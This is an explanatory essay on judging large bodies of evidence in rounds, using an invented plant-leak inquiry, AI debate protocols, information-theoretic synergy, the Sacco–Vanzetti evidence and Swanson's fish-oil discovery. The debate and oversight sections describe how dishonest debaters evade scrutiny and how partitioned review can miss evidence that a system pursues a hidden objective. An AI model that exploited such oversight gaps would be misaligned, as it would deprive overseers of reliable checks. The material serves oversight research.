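# Dividing a large body of evidence into clusters when relevance depends on combinations of items

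## How evidence is judged in rounds when there is too much for one judge

Hierarchical evaluation of evidence is a way to reach a verdict on more material than one judge can read. An organiser divides the material into groups, a separate reviewer or panel examines each group, and a final judge decides from what the reviewers report. Large inquiries and audits commonly work this way with human staff. Since 2018 AI researchers have studied related methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check unaided. The method can fail when settling the question requires combining documents that went to different reviewers, each of whom had no reason to mention the one they saw.

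### Two levels of reading

A person who spends five minutes on each of 1,000 records needs about 83 hours to read them once, and by the 900th has probably forgotten a detail in the 12th. Language models read much faster, but *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) identifies two problems with putting every source into one prompt: models get worse at retrieving information from the middle of a long text, and many uninformative sources can outweigh a few decisive ones.

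When there is too much evidence for one judge, it is usually read in two stages. An *item* is one unit of evidence, such as a document, a log entry or an experimental result, and the *corpus* is all the items that bear on the question. The organiser sorts the items into *clusters*. If every item belongs to exactly one cluster, the division is a *partition*. Each cluster then gets a *lower-level round*, which may be a debate, a review or a summary. Its participants work only with the items in that cluster and produce a *report* of limited length or fixed format. In the *upper-level round*, a judge uses the reports to reach a verdict, perhaps with the help of another debate.

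Suppose an inquiry into a leak at a plant has 1,000 records, and the organiser divides them into 20 clusters of 50. A technician noted in a maintenance log that they had fitted seals from batch B to a valve. The supplier warned in a notice to customers that batch B fails above 60°C. A sensor log shows the line at 70°C. The three records together explain the leak, but no two of them are enough.

Sorting by document type, the obvious method, puts the three records in three different clusters. The reviewer of the maintenance logs sees a routine seal change among dozens of other jobs. The reviewer of the supplier correspondence sees a temperature limit on one batch but can't tell whether or where the plant fitted it. The reviewer of the sensor logs sees a steady 70°C and no alarm. All three can do careful work and still have nothing to report. If each report runs to one page, the upper-level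 judge reads 20 pages instead of 1,000 records, so the average record gets a fiftieth of a page, and a routine seal change will get less.

Wu describes a running system that gives each reader, a language model, a single source and a short summary of earlier ones. The reader returns a conclusion, a grade of reliability, a rationale and a note of where the conclusion came from. A fixed rule then gives each source a weight: 0 if it has no determination, 0.3 if it has a determination but no grounded rationale, and 1.0 if it has both and is long enough. The system asserts a conclusion once its total weight reaches 1.0. This design lets an auditor trace each assertion to one reading, and it lets the system decline to answer. But it would probably fail on the leak, because three readers that each return "no determination" add nothing to the total. The summary of earlier sources might rescue the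 inference if it still mentioned batch B. Wu acknowledges that partitioning "forfeits joint reasoning across sources" and recommends a single prompt where sources are few, similar and uncontested.

### Debate and recursive decomposition

A lower-level round can be a debate instead of a summary by one reader. In AI debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, who may be a human or another model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check directly. Each debater sees the question and commits to an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner, so one debater gains only if the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds for a given kind of question, a debater does best by telling the truth,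 because the opponent gains by exposing a falsehood.

The full justification of an answer may be an enormous tree of points, counterpoints and replies. A debate follows one path down the tree, because each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, counting the primes below some large number. Alice states a total for the whole range and a total for the lower half. If her overall total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob names that half. They then do the same for that half. After about 20 halvings, a dispute over a million numbers is reduced to whether one number is prime, which the judge can check.

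The same method lets a judge rule on material too large to read, because the debaters can reveal small parts of it as they argue. Irving and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, using as the judge a simple classifier that saw only six pixels of an image. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. They add that the revealed parts must be genuine, because a debate about a coin flip, for example, is useless if nobody ever shows the coin.

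The prime-counting debate is a case of recursive decomposition, which means splitting a hard question into sub-questions, splitting those in turn, and combining the results into an answer. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described an idealised version in which a person can put sub-questions to copies of themselves, who can do the same with further copies, and so on. In debate the recursion normally follows a single branch. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that the debaters narrow the dispute step by step and the human judge rules only on the last sub-problem. Barnes and Christiano (*Writeup*, 2020) imposed this structure because the dishonest side in free-form debates often avoided giving precise answers and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of its argument. They had the debaters choose one claim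 and confined the next round to it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) formalizes the idea with a tree of sub-questions and a *one-step aggregator*, a simple rule for turning the answers to sub-questions into an answer to the question above them. All parties accept this rule before the debate starts. With *q* sub-questions at every step and *d* levels, checking every end point of the tree takes *q*<sup>*d*</sup> checks. Ten sub-questions at each of three levels would require 1,000 checks, most of which a good protocol avoids.

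The simplest aggregator is a logical AND, which counts a claim as true if all its sub-claims are true. This fails in the leak example. Suppose a debater claims that nothing in the records explains the leak, and supports this with 20 sub-claims, one for each cluster, that nothing in that cluster explains it. Every sub-claim is true, so an honest opponent who has to pick one to attack will lose. The error is in the aggregator, which is valid only if any explanation must lie within a single cluster. Prime counting avoids this problem because the total is the sum of the parts.

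Irving and colleagues describe a version of this problem, in which many judgements require weighing several lines of evidence together but a debate explores only one. They suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other be allowed to challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that it is unclear whether it gives the right result in general.

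### Dividing a question and dividing a corpus

Some of the problems with a partition, though, don't come from debate itself. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, only the judge lacks access to all the evidence. A debater who had read all 1,000 records could present the three decisive ones together and win. In a lower-level round, nobody works with more than 50 records, so there is no debater who would make that connection. Much of the difficulty disappears if AI debaters can read the entire corpus and the judge can count on one of them having a motive to bring up the connection. It returns when the corpus is too large for any one debater to consider at once.

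In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) considered material too large for the human expert to read and hoped that no one would have to read all of it. In their method, the expert breaks a question into sub-questions, AI assistants answer these, and the expert combines the answers, looking at small parts of the material as needed. They hoped that the questions would come to depend on smaller and smaller parts until each concerned an isolated fact.

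This can succeed even when the answer depends on widely scattered facts. In one of their test tasks, the system has to evaluate a variable defined in terms of two others, which are defined in terms of still others, so each definition shows what to look up next. Someone investigating the leak could work the same way, starting at the valve and asking which seals it had, which batch they came from, whether anyone has issued a warning about that batch, and how hot the line ran. Each answer suggests the next question, and the investigator needs to see only one record at a time.

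In partitioned reading, the organiser divides the corpus before anyone knows which facts belong together. The reviewers then work in parallel, without the earlier answers that guide the search in recursive questioning. Success with recursive questioning is therefore weak evidence that partitioned reading will succeed. The evidence for recursive questioning is itself thin. Christiano and colleagues used five toy algorithmic tasks with a hand-coded rule for splitting the questions, and they state that their results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. They also concede that solving the pieces of a problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the whole problem.

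Experiments published in 2026 suggest that debate can help a weak judge, though not reliably. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that adding a critic improved the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on their accuracy measure. It had no effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tended not to check what the critic said. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that human judges went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct after reading a debate, while results for AI judges were mixed. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a cooperative format in which two AI advisers resolve their disagreement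 step by step. This format beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

These results are about how well a single round works. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, for instance, the judge could see the whole problem and the whole proposed answer.

### Why the question is pressing now

The problem has become more urgent mainly because of research that AI systems carry out themselves. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not pursuing a hidden objective. At first, people would assemble the assessment from experiments that they and the agents had run. Later, the agents would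 increasingly assemble it, and people would look it over much as a funding body looks over the output of a grant.

Agents can produce research faster than people can, and Bowkis and colleagues expect such assessments to draw on much larger bodies of evidence than human research does. The volume is harmless if a single experiment settles the matter, but at the other extreme the reviewer has to consider all the pieces together, which is difficult once the evidence has been divided. An organiser could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but the verdict would then depend on the agent's choice. In the leak inquiry, this would mean trusting whoever made the selection to have noticed a seal change.

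Bowkis and colleagues suggest a different form of compression, which they call compactification. An agent would periodically write a small number of new research outputs meant to capture what the whole corpus had established, and a second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original corpus from these alone. More accurate predictions would earn a higher score. They propose this as future work and report no trial of it. A high score would show only that the short version preserves conclusions that somebody had already drawn. If no one had connected the seals with the temperature, the second agent would have no such conclusion to predict.

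Debate does not yet solve this problem. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols cannot properly recombine sub-answers that are probabilistic and correlated with one another. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the main debate protocols insufficient in at least some way. Buhl and colleagues are more hopeful, but they still list several conditions that debate must meet before a safety argument could rely on it, including protection against obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can feasibly find.

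Hierarchical debate over a partitioned corpus is therefore largely a proposal. Most of what is known about its likely behaviour comes from research on how language models process long documents, how distributed computing systems assign data to machines, and the theory of debate. Each field covers only part of the process, so its results may not hold for the whole.

### Where the leak can go unexplained

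The inquiry can miss the cause of the leak at several points, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. The first is when the items are grouped. If the seal record, the supplier's notice and the sensor reading land in the same cluster, an attentive reviewer can connect them immediately. Whether they do depends on how the organiser forms the clusters and whether an item may appear in more than one.

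If the three records go to different clusters, the upper-level judge can explain the leak only if one report mentions batch B on that valve, another the 60°C limit and a third the 70°C line. But a reviewer with one page for 50 records keeps what looks important, and each of these details looks important only to someone who knows the other two.

If all three details do get through, the outcome depends on how the upper-level round combines the reports. A judge who reads the 20 pages side by side may notice that batch B occurs in two of them. A rule that counts conclusions returns a confident "no cause found", because none of the 20 reports names a cause. Counting can also mislead in the opposite direction, because several records may come from a single observation. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) states formally that the number of records can differ from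 the number of independent sources behind them.

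## When several items matter only together

The seal change, the supplier's notice and the sensor reading together explain the leak, but each is almost useless alone. Working out how a partition affects such records requires a measure of what an item contributes alone and in combination with others.

### Measuring joint relevance

The simplest case has two fair coins, tossed separately, with results X and Y. The hypothesis H is that they landed differently, which has probability 1/2 before anyone looks. If a reviewer learns only that X is heads, H is true only if Y is tails, so its probability is still 1/2. Learning only Y doesn't change the probability either. A reviewer who sees both coins knows whether H is true.

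Information theorists express this with *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Here *I*(H; X) = 0, *I*(H; Y) = 0 and *I*(H; X, Y) = 1. The same thing happens with more coins if the hypothesis is that the number of heads is odd. With three coins, any two give 0 bits about the hypothesis and all three give 1, so a search through every pair of items would find nothing. Groups of research papers can likewise depend on one another even though no two are correlated.

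A *jointly decisive set* is a set of items that together settle or sharply shift the answer, while no smaller selection from them does. More exactly, if the judge would accept a hypothesis at a probability of, say, 80%, a set is jointly decisive when all its items together take the probability past 80% and no smaller selection from them does. The definition is the same for a set that counts against a hypothesis, except that the items must take the probability below a lower threshold. The *order* of the set is the number of items in it, so the two coins have order two.

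Each valve record, unlike each coin, carries a little information on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before opening any record the inquiry assigns a 10% chance to each of three claims, which it treats as independent: this valve has seals from batch B, batch B fails above 60°C, and the line ran hotter than that. If all three are true, there is a 90% chance that heat destroyed the seals and caused the leak. If any of them is false, this explanation is wrong. Its prior probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09%.

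Any one of the records raises this to 0.9%, any two raise it to 9%, and all three raise it to 90%. With a threshold of 80%, the three records are a jointly decisive set of order three.

The rise from 0.09% to 0.9% is tenfold, so the reviewer of the maintenance logs could in principle notice it. But many other lines in the log raise the probability of some other explanation by as much. For example, a replaced gasket makes a faulty gasket more likely, and a new pump makes a badly fitted pump more likely. The reviewer ends up with dozens of explanations at around 1% and no reason to put this one in the report.

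Even a perfect report on the strength of each record would not be enough to judge their combined strength. The usual measure of strength is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the record is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. When items are independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, their ratios multiply. Each valve record has a ratio of about 10, so an upper-level judge who multiplied them would get about 1,000 and conclude that the explanation has a 48% chance of being right. The true ratio for the three together is about 10,000, which gives 90%. The records aren't independent in this sense, because when the explanation is false, all three conditions hold at once much less often than the separate ratios imply.

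### Synergy and redundancy

Items have *synergy* when they carry more information together than separately, and *redundancy* when they repeat each other. Two photocopies of one laboratory result are fully redundant, and the two coins are fully synergistic. Most pairs are somewhere in between, and many have some of both.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate the two. For two items, they split the total information about the answer into four parts that are never negative:

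*I*(H; X, Y) = unique to X + unique to Y + redundant + synergistic

Taken alone, X and Y each carry their unique information plus the redundant information. An older measure, co-information, adds these two amounts and subtracts the information X and Y carry jointly. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that the result equals redundancy minus synergy, so a pair with a lot of both can appear to have little of either.

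One of Williams and Beer's examples, put in terms of the plant, has three equally likely causes of a leak: the pump, the valve and the pipe. One record shows whether it was the pump and another whether it was the valve. Each record alone provides 0.92 bits of information about the cause, and the two together identify it, which takes 1.58 bits. On their measure, each record has a third of a bit of unique information, the two share 0.58 bits, and another third of a bit is synergistic because it takes both records to establish that the pipe was the cause. Co-information is 0.25 bits, which looks like mild redundancy and gives no sign of the synergy.

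Researchers accept the idea of such a decomposition more readily than they accept Williams and Beer's formula for redundancy. Suppose the question is how two independent coins landed, and each of two records gives the result for a different coin. The records have nothing in common, yet the formula gives a full bit of redundancy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the formula doesn't fully capture what redundancy means and offers a geometric alternative. *From Babel to Boole* (2023) cites about a dozen rivals to the formula. The dispute doesn't affect the parity case, because each coin alone has no information about H. An item can't share more information than it has, so any decomposition without negative parts must count the whole bit as synergy.

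A second way to describe the difference is to give every set of items A a value *v*(A), such as the amount by which it raises the probability of the right answer. The value function is *submodular* if an item adds less, or at least no more, the more the reader already has:

*v*(A ∪ {i}) − *v*(A) ≥ *v*(B ∪ {i}) − *v*(B), whenever A is part of B and i is not in B.

A function is *supermodular* if the inequality is always reversed. Two photocopies give a submodular function, because the second adds nothing. The valve records give a supermodular one. The first record adds 0.8 percentage points to the probability of the right explanation, the second adds 8 and the third adds 81.

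If value is submodular, the clusters' separate values add up to at least the value of the whole corpus, and often more, but if it is supermodular, the sum can be far too low. The three valve records are worth a total of 2.4 points when read separately and 90 when read together. Theorems about dividing data among many machines generally assume that value is submodular, so they don't cover the valve example.

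A real corpus usually fits neither description. If the plant kept ten copies of the supplier's notice, the first copy would be worth 81 points to someone who had the other two records, and the remaining nine would be worth nothing. An organiser therefore can't correct for grouping by always raising the estimated value of the evidence or always lowering it.

### Different ways for items to depend on each other

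The valve records form a chain of premises, in which each record supplies one step and the conclusion needs them all. *The evidential foundations of probabilistic reasoning* (Juchli, 2013), a review of David Schum's work on evidence, describes what Schum called inferential drag, meaning that each extra stage of reasoning generally weakens the force of the evidence the chain starts from. A long chain may therefore establish little, even when the conclusion needs every item in it.

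In other cases one item undercuts another. A laboratory finds a contaminant in a sample, but a calibration log shows that the instrument gave false positives that week. If the two items are in different clusters, whoever reads the finding will consider it decisive, because the log will have been set aside elsewhere as irrelevant. The lower-level round then produces a confident but wrong report, whereas in the valve case it produces a report with nothing in it.

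An indirect comparison joins two findings through something they share. In one trial, drug A cut deaths from 10% to 8% compared with a placebo, and in another, drug B cut them from 10% to 5%. Neither trial compared the drugs with each other, but the results together suggest that B is better. The inference also depends on the trials having had similar patients, and the evidence for that may be in a third document.

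Finally, a pattern may be visible only in the aggregate. Suppose 20 hospitals each expect one case of a rare side effect a year, and each sees two. A hospital would see two or more by chance about one year in four, so no reviewer would mention it. But 40 cases in total, where 20 were expected, would happen by chance only about once in 20,000 years. This example has no synergy. The hospitals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply correctly, and an upper-level judge who received the 20 counts could add them up. The signal is lost only if the reviewers leave out anything that looks normal, so a fixed space for the count in each report would preserve it. In the valve example, a fixed space would help only if the organiser had already guessed that seal batches mattered.

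### Schum on the evidence in a murder trial

Schum, a professor of law and engineering, spent decades studying how items of evidence on any subject combine. He and the statistician Jay Kadane analysed the case of Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two anarchists whom a Massachusetts jury convicted in 1921 of murdering a payroll guard. In *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, Schum (1999) describes how he and Kadane placed 395 items of evidence, 226 from the trial and 169 from later years, in a network of arguments linking them to the charge.

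Schum's example of synergy is the firearms evidence. The prosecution claimed that the fatal bullet came from a Colt pistol and that Sacco was carrying this pistol when he was arrested. Even if this were true, Schum writes, it would not be very persuasive by itself, because someone else might have fired Sacco's Colt during the crime. Other evidence suggested that Sacco had fired it. A factory worker named Peiser said he saw Sacco fire a weapon, and there was evidence about who owned the Colt and whether it was the gun the police had taken from Sacco. The match between bullet and pistol is stronger evidence against Sacco if there is reason to think he fired that pistol. In Schum's terms, the two events are not independent given the hypothesis, which is also why multiplying the likelihood ratios gave the wrong result in the valve example.

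His example of redundancy also involves Peiser, who identified Sacco as a man he had seen at the scene. A second witness, Wade, would say only that he saw a man there who looked like Sacco. If Peiser is perfectly credible, Wade's testimony adds nothing, because if Sacco was there then so was a man who looked like him. It has value only to the extent that Peiser might be wrong.

A third witness, Constantino, worked with Peiser and testified that several workers, including Peiser, dived under a workbench when the shots were fired. By itself this has no bearing on who shot the guard, so a reviewer who had only Constantino's statement would probably leave it out. Combined with Peiser's testimony, it suggests that Peiser could not have seen what he described. It also restores some of the value of Wade's testimony, because Wade is no longer repeating what a reliable witness said.

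Schum calls items like Constantino's "ancillary" because they bear on the strength of other evidence but have no direct connection to the charge. He and Kadane classed 231 of the 395 items (58%) as ancillary and the other 164 as directly relevant. If that proportion is typical, it is a problem for partitioned reading, since readers would need to see more than half the items alongside some other item to recognize their relevance. But the proportion comes from a single famous case and depends on two analysts' judgement about how to class each item. Most ancillary items probably make little difference to the verdict even when read with the evidence they bear on.

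According to Juchli, the practical lesson of Schum's work is that people overstate the joint force of the evidence when they ignore redundancy and understate it when they ignore synergy. Schum could identify both because he and Kadane had all 395 items in front of them.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a similar structure in published medical research. People with Raynaud's syndrome lose blood flow to their fingers in the cold. Swanson noticed that one set of articles described abnormalities in these patients' blood, and that another set described changes to the blood from dietary fish oil that should help. Nobody had suggested in print that fish oil might treat Raynaud's.

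*EpiphaNet*, a paper about a software tool for making such discoveries, describes Swanson's search. He began with articles on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had thicker blood and less flexible red blood cells than normal. He then looked for articles about these blood factors whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Some of them showed that fish oil thinned blood and made red cells more flexible. The linking terms "blood viscosity" and "red cell deformability" occurred in both sets of articles.

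Other routes led to the same conclusion. *FORUM*, a paper on a database of links between chemicals and diseases, describes one through eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid in fish oil. The acid increases the body's production of a substance called PGI3, which resembles PGI2. Doctors used PGI2 to treat Raynaud's because it widens blood vessels and keeps platelets from clumping.

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures complementary if together they reveal something that neither reveals alone, and noninteractive if they don't cite each other and no later article cites them together. They blame this lack of interaction on specialisation, because scientists deal with the growth of research by splitting into fields small enough to follow, and each field then neglects its connections with the others. The reading of a whole science is therefore divided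 into parts, although nobody planned the division.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College reported a clinical trial in 1988 and published it in full as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, and timed how long cold exposure took to stop the blood flow in a finger. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form without an underlying disease, benefited. Among the primary patients who had reacted to the cold at the start, five of 11 on fish oil could no longer be made to react at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

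In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) took the trial as support for his main point. The trial is encouraging but small. Its two main comparisons had p-values of 0.04 and 0.05, and a different result in a couple of patients could have changed the second. The researchers said they ran the trial because these fatty acids help blood vessels cope with a shortage of blood, so they may have come to the idea by themselves. Swanson and Smalheiser accept that nobody can tell what individual scientists had privately thought of, and claim only that the connection was missing from the public record.

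Fish oil would also have been easy to overlook in a mechanical search. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a program ranked everything connected with Raynaud's through shared terms. Fish oil came 1,025th by the number of shared terms and 1,512th by a score based on mutual information. But the ranking depends heavily on the method. In *Toward Discovery Support Systems*, Gordon and Lindsay (1996) reproduced the discovery with statistics on how often words occurred within each literature.

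### How many items a decisive set usually has

The work needed to avoid splitting related items across clusters depends on how many items matter together. The plant's 1,000 records contain 499,500 pairs, but about 166 million triples. It would be useful to know how often real questions depend on combinations of two, three, or ten items.

The largest body of data comes from multi-hop question answering, a test for language models in which each answer requires facts from several documents. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) explains that the number of "hops" here is the number of documents or passages needed, not the number of inference steps, so it is close to the order of a decisive set. *GRITHopper* (2025), a paper on document retrieval, counts the hops in the training questions of several such datasets. Two of them, HoVer and ExFever, contain claims to check rather than questions.

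| Dataset | Examples | One item | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90,447 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MuSiQue | 19,938 | 0% | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| ExFever | 28,774 | 4% | 61% | 35% | 0% |
| HoVer | 10,280 | 37% | 54% | 9% | 1% |

Pairs are the most common in every row, and nothing goes above four. But these numbers mostly reflect how people built the datasets. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni et al., 2025) describes each MuSiQue question as composed of two to four simpler ones, so the dataset could not include a question of order five. According to *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey*, such questions take a lot of labour to write, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as hops are added, which gives designers a strong reason to stop early. The HoVer row has a further problem, because more than a third of the claims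 turned out to need only one item once the GRITHopper researchers removed duplicated evidence.

The documents in these datasets are also easier to connect than the valve records. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) describes how annotators for WikiHop, another dataset of this kind, followed existing links from one Wikipedia page to the next, so a reader of the first page could see where to go next.

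Literature-based discovery, the field that grew out of Swanson's work, also suggests that the sets are small, and for a similar reason. Swanson looked for a link between A and B in one literature and between B and C in another, and this kind of search finds pairs. The count still depends on what one treats as an item. Two articles about blood viscosity can make the case for fish oil, and most accounts give it three associations in all. *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications* (Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues, 2013) breaks these down into 16 more detailed ones. Swanson and Smalheiser list 11 indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine, and five between the amino acid arginine and a growth-related hormone.

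Most of those connections support the link independently. A reader who finds one of the 11 has some reason to investigate magnesium, and finding more strengthens the case. The discovery is therefore much harder to lose than the cause of the leak, where everything depends on the same three records. The standard of proof is also lower, since Swanson and Smalheiser say they want to draw attention to a possible link, not prove it. Confirming a link might take many more items.

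The court case suggests somewhat larger sets. The argument that Sacco fired the fatal shot used four items: the bullet match, Peiser's account of the shooting, the ownership of the Colt and its identification as the gun from the arrest. That count excludes any evidence about whether the witnesses were reliable. Planning for pairs and triples first would be reasonable, because they certainly occur and are the easiest to protect. But there is little reason in the data to think that larger sets are rare, since they are harder to notice and to write test questions about. A better estimate would come from taking finished inquiries, as Schum and Kadane did with one trial, and counting the records that each important conclusion required.

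## Ways of sorting items into clusters

If an organiser divides 1,000 records into 20 clusters of 50, each cluster contains 1,225 pairs of records, so 24,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs stay together. Every division into 20 equal clusters keeps the same number of pairs together, so the grouping rule affects only which pairs they are. A rule that keeps one kind of pair together more often than chance would must keep another kind together less often.

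To apply each rule to the leak, suppose the entry in the maintenance log is from March and reads "line 4, valve V12, seals replaced, batch B". The supplier sent its notice in June. The sensor reading is from line 4 in August, when valve V12 leaked.

### Source, time, case and topic

The easiest rule to apply is to sort records by source. An organiser who knows which department or system produced each record can form clusters of maintenance logs, correspondence and sensor logs without reading them. A reviewer who reads only maintenance logs learns the abbreviations and can more easily notice a missing page or an entry that contradicts an earlier one. A stricter version groups all items derived from the same observation, which mainly affects how much weight they receive.

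Sorting by source almost surely separates the three valve records, as sorting by document type did. It will also separate related items in many other inquiries, because independent confirmation of a claim usually comes from another source. So does evidence that undercuts the claim, such as a calibration log that discredits a laboratory's finding.

To sort by time, the organiser puts the records in date order and cuts them into 20 stretches. If the records are spread evenly over a year, each stretch covers about 18 days. This keeps an alarm together with the shutdown that followed an hour later. It separates the valve records, which are months apart, and generally separates a slow cause from its effect.

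Sorting by case means opening a file for each event, patient or piece of equipment. If the plant has a file for each line, the seal record and the sensor reading both go into the file for line 4. The supplier's notice doesn't, because the supplier doesn't know which of its customers' lines have seals from batch B. The reviewer of line 4 therefore has two of the three records. On the invented figures used earlier, this raises the probability of the right explanation from 0.09% to 9%, which may be enough for the reviewer to mention it in the report. Sorting by case works poorly for general information, such as safety notices, technical standards and research papers, because it is relevant to many cases but isn't about any particular one.

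To sort by topic, the organiser writes a list of subjects, and a person or a language model assigns each item to the subject that fits best. The valve records would probably go under headings such as "routine maintenance", "supplier quality" and "operating conditions". A heading for "seals" might group the seal record with the notice, but the temperature reading would still be elsewhere. Only a heading like "seals exposed to too much heat" would group all three, and an organiser who thought of it would already have guessed the cause.

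### Similarity of text

Clustering by similarity requires no list of subjects. An *embedding* model converts each item into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

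The simplest clustering method is *k-means*. The organiser chooses the number of clusters, and the program picks a centre for each, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. Each item ends up in exactly one cluster. A *Gaussian mixture model* instead treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud of points:

P(x) = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> N(x; μ<sub>k</sub>, Σ<sub>k</sub>)

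Here π<sub>k</sub> is the share of items in cloud *k*, and N is a bell curve with centre μ<sub>k</sub> and spread Σ<sub>k</sub>. The fitted model gives each item a probability of belonging to each cloud, so an item that fits two clouds can go in both. Researchers call this soft clustering. It produces a set of clusters in which an item may appear more than once, which we call an *overlapping cover*.

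Similarity is a poor guide to which items are relevant together. For example, if a crude embedding records only which words occur, and every record has 20 different words, two entries about seal changes on different valves might share 16 words, giving a cosine similarity of 0.8. The seal record and the supplier's notice might share "seals", "batch" and "B", giving 0.15, and the notice and the sensor log might share only "°C", giving 0.05. Real embedding models account for synonyms and related ideas, so their figures would differ, but a routine seal change would still be closest to other routine seal changes. If the plant made 60 of them that year, they could fill a cluster of 50.

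Items that complement each other often share one linking term, while most of the text in each is about something else. For example, Swanson's articles on Raynaud's syndrome and fish oil shared only a few terms about blood.

Long items make this worse. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that when a document covers several themes, compressing it into a single vector dilutes the details in favour of the dominant themes. If the item is a whole page of the maintenance log with 40 jobs on it, the batch number of one set of seals will hardly affect the vector. Cutting documents into smaller pieces helps, but the pieces can lose their context. A line reading "seals replaced, batch B" is much less useful without the heading that identifies the valve.

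### RAPTOR

The best-known system that clusters by similarity and then summarises is RAPTOR. Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *RAPTOR*, designed it to help language models answer questions about texts too long to read at once. The program cuts a text into pieces of about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and computes an embedding for each. Distances between vectors with hundreds of dimensions can be misleading, so it reduces the number of dimensions. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to find broad themes, and fits further mixtures within each theme. To choose the number of clusters, it minimises the Bayesian information criterion:

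BIC = *k* ln *N* − 2 ln *L*

*N* is the number of pieces, *k* is the number of parameters in the model, and *L* measures how well the model fits. Adding a cluster improves the fit but also adds parameters, so the criterion limits the number of clusters.

A language model writes a summary of each cluster. The program then embeds and clusters the summaries, and the model summarises the new clusters. This repeats until further clustering is no longer useful. The result is a tree with the original text at the bottom and the most general summaries at the top. On average, a summary covered 6.7 pieces of text and was 28% as long as the text it summarised. To answer a question, the program searches every level of the tree at once and gives the answering model the closest matches.

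With GPT-4, RAPTOR scored 82.6% on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on passages of about 5,000 tokens, where the previous best was 62.3%. The earlier system used a much weaker language model, so the tree probably accounts for little of the gap. Sarthi and colleagues also compared versions that all used the same small model. The score was 54.9% without the tree, 56.6% with it, and 55.8% when the tree was built from runs of seven consecutive pieces instead of similarity clusters. Having summaries at all therefore accounted for about half of the 1.7-point gain, and clustering by similarity added the other 0.8 points. The models tested are now several generations old.

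Later comparisons have been less favourable to RAPTOR. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) tested it on 113 questions about five books. RAPTOR looks very accurate if a high-level summary counts as a hit whenever it covers the right chapter, because such summaries cover many chapters. On a stricter measure, its lead over a plain search of the original pieces was not significant (p = 0.29), and less of what it retrieved came from the right chapter. The paper was promoting a rival method, and its test used a simpler technique for reducing dimensions than RAPTOR does. But according to a review in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), Laitenberger and colleagues also found in 2025 that retrieving passages and keeping them in their original order matched or beat more elaborate systems. Hierarchy does sometimes help, since the review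 also mentions an earlier two-stage method that improved retrieval by up to 12 points.

In all these tests, clustering mistakes do less harm than they would in partitioned reading. RAPTOR keeps the original pieces available, so a search can still find one that was put in the wrong cluster, and the question is known before the search starts. In a lower-level round of partitioned reading, reviewers can see only the items in their own cluster.

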